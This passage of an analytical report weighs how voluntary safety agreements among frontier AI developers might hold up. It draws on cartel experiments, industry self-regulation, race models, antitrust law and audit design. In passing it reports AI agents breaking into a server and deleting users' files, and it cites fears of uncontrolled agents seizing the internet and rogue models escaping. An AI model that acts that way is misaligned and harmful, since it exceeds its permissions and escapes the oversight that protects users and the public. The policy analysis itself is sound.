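Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that firms earned more when they could talk to each other, whatever the size of the group, and that the gain was largest in medium-sized groups. Most experiments on the number of firms did not allow communication, so their results apply more to silent understandings than to negotiated agreements.

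### Why price agreements are only a partial guide

In some ways, a safety agreement is easier to keep than a price-fixing agreement. Price-fixing is illegal, so firms have to hide it and can't go to court when someone cheats. Firms can usually publish a safety standard, hire inspectors and ask the government to enforce it, although antitrust law may limit the penalties. They may also have less reason to cheat, because neglecting safety can harm the firm that does it, while cutting prices takes customers from rivals.

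A safety standard is also harder to keep than a price agreement because poor safety work can stay hidden for years, while a lower price is visible at once. Suppose good practice keeps a plant's chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 a year and neglect doubles it. A careful plant then has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and a careless one has a 98% chance. Rivals can't tell the two apart from their accident records, so they have to inspect the plants.

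When a firm breaks a price agreement by cutting its price, the others can punish it by cutting theirs, which also pleases customers. If firms respond to poor safety by lowering their own standards, they add to the danger for everyone, so a safety agreement needs another kind of penalty, such as higher insurance costs or the loss of a licence.

The laboratory results still give reason to expect that, if nothing else changes, an agreement becomes harder to keep as more firms join. Legal powers can hold together a far larger group than any in these experiments, as FINRA's do. INPO had few members, close inspections, penalties and a regulator all at once, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most. Certification in Responsible Care comes closest to a test of a single change. It added outside checks but no regulator to enforce the codes, and it made no measurable difference.

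| | Number of parties | Visibility of breaches | Sanctions | State backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | 130 to 160 firms in King and Lenox's study | Low, since members assessed themselves | Expulsion, unused by the late 1990s | None for the codes | Members cut emissions no faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Over 100 firms | Auditors check management systems | Certification is compulsory for members | None for the codes | Certification had no significant effect on accidents or emissions up to 2010 |
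| INPO | A few dozen power companies | High for inspectors, low for the public | Pressure on executives and boards, insurance costs | The NRC can fine owners and close plants | No nuclear accident since 1979, but several possible causes |
| FINRA | More than 3,000 firms | Inspections, complaints and public records | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Compulsory membership, with SEC oversight | Enforceable rules, but repeated misconduct |
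| Laboratory markets without talking | 2 to 5 firms | High, since output affects the price immediately | Only retaliation by the other firms | None | Some pairs cooperated, but no group of four or five did so permanently |

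## What do the findings imply for safety agreements among AI developers?

By early December 2026, the leading AI developers had joined several overlapping, voluntary safety arrangements. Most were only months old, so nobody could yet measure how well the members kept their promises. Evidence on other coalitions can still help predict which promises will be hard to keep.

### What have the companies agreed to?

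The oldest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Members share safety research and warn each other about threats.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). It also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

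Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September. He feared that large groups of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

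Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Hassabis, who called in July for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. The authority would set standards for these tests and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

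The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more members. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the approach as self-regulatory.

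On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they will check.

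| Arrangement | Companies | What they promise or plan | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Shared research and warnings | None known |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | None |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutting down systems that go wrong | Unclear |
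| Standards Authority (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Common tests, incident reports, certified auditors | Not announced |

Six countries also signed the Paris call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row of the table.

### Which safety practices need everyone?

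Preventing a catastrophe may be a weak-link task. If a model that escaped from one company could cause harm worldwide, the other companies' precautions might not protect anyone. Even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

However, the comparison with the dikes on Anarchia isn't exact, because one careful developer reduces the total risk even if the others do nothing, while a landowner gains nothing by building higher than the lowest dike. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes a total risk of 27%. If one cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 20%. If all three do, it falls to 3%. The weakest company would also matter less if careful developers' systems could detect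 and stop another company's rogue model, but nobody knows whether they could.

Other safety practices combine in different ways.

| Practice | How contributions combine | Does it need everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the most dangerous models under control | One failure may harm everybody | Possibly | Doubt about the others |
| Research into safer methods | The best result can help everybody | No | Free riding |
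| Warnings about incidents and flaws | Each warning adds something | No | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Common tests and qualifications for auditors | They are more useful the more companies share them | No, but most should take part | Agreeing on whose method to use |
| Slower development | Anyone who keeps going may gain an advantage | Nearly | Temptation, outsiders and antitrust law |

Companies can share research and warnings without waiting for every rival to agree. Anthropic, for instance, searched its test records and found its own incidents soon after OpenAI disclosed its failure, even though there was no joint rule on speed. If an agreement made these easy practices conditional on harder ones, such as slowing down, companies would lose the benefits for as long as one of them refused to slow down.

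### An agreement has to work at two levels

Having only a few members should make an agreement easier to reach. In Van Huyck and colleagues' weak-link game, a player in a group of four should make the highest effort only if he is at least 79% sure that each of the others will too. In a group of six, the number that signed the Accord, he must be at least 87% sure. These figures depend on the experiment's payoffs, and would be 63% and 76% if effort cost half as much. Companies can also talk to each other, inspect each other and change course, so the figures illustrate how the need for trust grows with the size of the group but don't forecast whether an agreement will hold.

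Players in the experiment could carry out their own choices, but a chief executive who promises safe testing relies on researchers, engineers, security staff and outside testers. In the earlier example of a test that depends on five groups, a company that fully intends to comply does so in 86% of tests, or nearly 99% with an independent monitor.

The table shows how sure each company would have to be of another's good intentions, once it allows for the other's mistakes.

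| | Four companies | Six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone carries out its intentions perfectly | 79% | 87% |
| Each company has a monitor | 81% | 88% |
| No company has a monitor | 92% | Impossible |

With six companies and no monitors, even complete confidence in the others' good faith isn't enough, because 86% is below the 87% that the game requires. The exact cut-off doesn't matter for real companies, but the calculation shows why a promise between chief executives may be worth little if their departments can't keep it.

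The two levels can also damage each other. If six companies without monitors each run one test, all six tests are carried out safely only 40% of the time. Rivals who can't tell a mistake from cheating may abandon the rule after either. The agreement would then last fewer than two rounds of tests on average, compared with about twelve if the companies had monitors.

The public accounts of the 2026 incidents mostly describe missed warnings and faulty test environments, not attempts to deceive rivals. Harsh penalties for every failure would give companies a reason to look less carefully or report less. Inspectors therefore have to find out whether a failure happened and why. The nuclear industry's inspectors keep their reports confidential partly so that staff will speak frankly, but confidential reports among AI developers would make it harder for the public to learn of a cover-up.

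### Can knowing too much about rivals be dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model that casts doubt on openness. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

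A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

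*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then decides the race more than risk-taking does.

The other two cases have longer formulas. The table uses all three formulas with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage of dropping every precaution.

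| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

In the model, knowing about capabilities raises the risk of disaster because it helps teams see when taking risks will benefit them. A team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result in the same direction, as its title indicates. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

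Even so, the model provides only a weak argument against transparency. In the table, hiding all information from six teams reduces the risk from 72% to 67%. Halving their enmity reduces it to about 50%, even if every team still knows everything. Openness could therefore make the race safer if it built enough trust, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Complete ignorance is also unrealistic, because companies test their own models and can test their rivals' models once those are on sale.

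The information in the model is also about capability. A safety agreement mainly needs information about precautions, such as whether a test environment is sealed and monitored. Companies could publish this and show details of unreleased AI systems only to inspectors. The two kinds of information overlap, since a report that an agent broke into a server also reveals how well the agent can hack. But publishing the report some weeks later would reveal less about who is ahead when it comes out.

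Armstrong and colleagues say the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A merger would replace an agreement between rivals with a single management, but the larger organisation would have more layers and departments to coordinate. Outsiders would also have fewer companies to compare, and competition authorities would probably object.

### Would slowing down alone help?

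In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the pace of AI development. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of every laboratory.

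With *N* laboratories, one more month of delay is worthwhile for a single laboratory only if it reduces the hazard (roughly, the total risk over the period) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second term reflects the incentive to win the contest. Under a common rule, all laboratories arrive at the same time, so none loses its place in the contest and the requirement falls to *r*. In Gan's example with three laboratories, it falls from 8.3% a month to 0.25%.

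| | Share of computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% risk and the 18-month period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show how dangerous the real race is or how much of the danger comes from competition. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would make laboratories choose that share. The best common rule is also close to a complete halt for more than five years,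 which no government or company has agreed to.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, and its rivals may speed up. They will match a small slowdown only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that a laboratory keeps whether it wins or not, where *N* is the number of laboratories. That threshold is 3 times with three laboratories, 8 with four and 24 with six, so rivals are less likely to follow a laboratory that slows down when there are more of them.

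Gan also argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it audits safety but sets no speed limit. It could still reduce the risk by requiring more safety work. If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, although the laboratories would respond by racing faster. But the Accord doesn't specify how much safety work a company must do.

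Armstrong and colleagues found that learning a rival is close behind makes the race more intense, but sharing the rival's discoveries would have the opposite effect. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capability, none could gain the lead they are racing for, and Gan's laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, laboratories publish late and leave much out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

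In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that racing benefits even the racer. On the usual view, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that this view underestimates the risks, may exaggerate the prize, and ignores how one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, a developer would gladly go slower as long as it expected its rivals to do the same, so an agreement would mainly need to reassure each developer that the others will slow down. If the usual view is right, an agreement also needs penalties, because a company that is sure its rivals will wait has the most to gain by going ahead. Nobody knows which view describes the companies better, so it would be risky to design an agreement that works only if the more hopeful one is correct.

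### Companies outside the agreement

Outsiders weaken a speed limit more than they weaken other safety practices. According to the estimates for 2026, the best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If the leaders stopped for a year while the open-model developers continued at the same pace, the outsiders would end up five to eight months ahead. This is probably an overestimate, because followers save much of their effort by copying leaders and would have less to copy. But even an outsider that only caught up could win customers and pressure the companies that stopped to start again.

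Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it, so promises to shut down a dangerous system mean little. The developer has to take precautions before release.

None of the signatories that BetaKit names is Chinese, and China's government hasn't signed the Paris call. Companies in a voluntary American scheme have little influence over Chinese rivals, and the Trump administration has said it wants American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones. This makes a long common pause among American companies unlikely, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid sealed tests or independent inspections, which take little time compared with how far behind the outsiders are.

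Governments could use access to their markets to influence developers that have not joined a safety agreement. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union admit only AI systems that have passed safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A Chinese or American company outside every agreement would then still have to meet the standard to sell there. The proposal would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and a country that wanted the newest systems could be tempted to admit one that had not passed.

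Nvidia may also have some influence, because it sells chips to many developers that have not signed any agreement. It could require its customers to accept audits, but none of the Accord's four layers concerns Nvidia's sales.

### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the subscribers say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and cite the July statement as evidence that it began earlier.

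The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements between the companies, arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News.

Precedent gives the plaintiffs some support. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. However, the replies of 12 September were public messages of support. As reported, they set no speed, date or penalty, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies agreed on anything definite.

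Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude and stifle competition.

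Altman's answer is more convincing for some practices than for others. A company can hire an auditor, seal its test environments or publish reports of its incidents without asking a rival. A joint limit on speed is much closer to the restrictions on output that antitrust law exists to prevent. Common technical standards fall in between. Crowell & Moring says the Accord's promise that the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns.

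Legal uncertainty adds to *D*, the cost of dealing across company boundaries, even if the lawsuit fails. Lawyers have to attend the meetings, and companies may avoid writing down who must do what. The uncertainty also makes penalties harder to agree on, as chemical makers found. The brokers' system avoids much of this because Congress authorised it and a federal regulator approves most of its rules. The three companies want to copy that system, but without government oversight their version would lack its protection from lawsuits and could not make membership compulsory.

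### Do the rules protect the public or the leaders?

Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits his claim that he doesn't oppose common standards in principle.

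Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, has also warned that safety rules could entrench the leading companies. He is one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force whose members met the Accord's signatories in December.

Safety rules can hurt smaller companies more than large ones, even if nobody intends it, because many safety costs, such as staffing a post around the clock, are much the same for a company of any size. To reduce this burden, rules could apply only to models above a certain level of capability, and smaller developers could share monitors or testing centres. Outsiders could also have seats on the body that writes the rules. But an exemption based on company size alone would be a mistake, since a small company can rent enough chips to train a dangerous model.

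Mark Zuckerberg has questioned whether the industry needs to slow down together. In September, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the news site ETV Bharat. His argument suggests that companies already have reason to be careful, since a dangerous product harms the company that sells it. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed down without an agreement. Anthropic froze its training environments in April, and OpenAI made costly pauses after the July incident.

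These reasons are stronger for some harms than for others. A company will lose customers if its agent deletes their files, but the company bears only a small part of the loss if it harms the whole world. In Gan's model, even laboratories acting together ignore losses outside the industry. The estimates that members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents but polluted more weakly support this distinction. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore a good reason to leave ordinary product safety, but not catastrophic risks, to each company. Several of the delays he and others can cite also came after something had gone wrong, and all four developers with reported incidents already had the same commercial reasons to be careful.

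### Which features does the evidence support?

The best evidence on a single feature of a safety agreement concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that were required to have pollution audits. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported that a plant met the limit when it did not. For one group of factories, a central fund paid the auditors instead. These auditors were assigned to factories at random and knew that someone might recheck their measurements. Their reports became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI developers, because AI safety is harder to measure than pollution and Gujarat had a regulator who could act on the reports.

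| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses and pays its auditor | A randomised experiment in Gujarat | Strong there, untested for AI |
| Inspectors watch the work itself and see test records | Chemical makers' certificates for management systems had no measurable effect, while nuclear plants had intrusive inspections and a good record | Moderate |
| A law or regulator stands behind the rules | Nuclear companies and brokers had this, and chemical makers' codes did not | Moderate, because the industries differ in many ways |
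| Each company monitors every risky test and names someone who can stop it | Missed warnings at OpenAI and test failures at Anthropic | Moderate on the causes, weak on the remedy |
| A few companies start, and others join once they can see the record | Laboratory groups that grew slowly | Weak to moderate |
| Research and warnings don't wait for a deal on speed | How the contributions combine, and Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure | Moderate |
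| Companies publish their precautions but show unreleased capabilities only to inspectors | A theoretical model | Weak |
| Any speed limit applies to all leading developers | Theoretical models and laboratory markets | Moderate on why one company's restraint achieves little, weak on how much a common limit would help |

Starting small has a drawback here, because a developer outside the group can still cause an accident that harms the members. A small founding group is a good way to test inspections and build a record, but an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe can't stay that small.

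The Accord's internal team and board committee address the problem inside each company, and its external auditor could help with the problem between companies. But each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and the six auditors may apply six different standards. The planned Standards Authority could improve this if it assigned auditors from a common pool as well as certifying them. State laws may also help. According to Crowell & Moring, California has created a process for validating AI auditors and Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. Unless such a law or a regulator gives the audits some force, a developer that receives a bad report can keep it private and continue as before.
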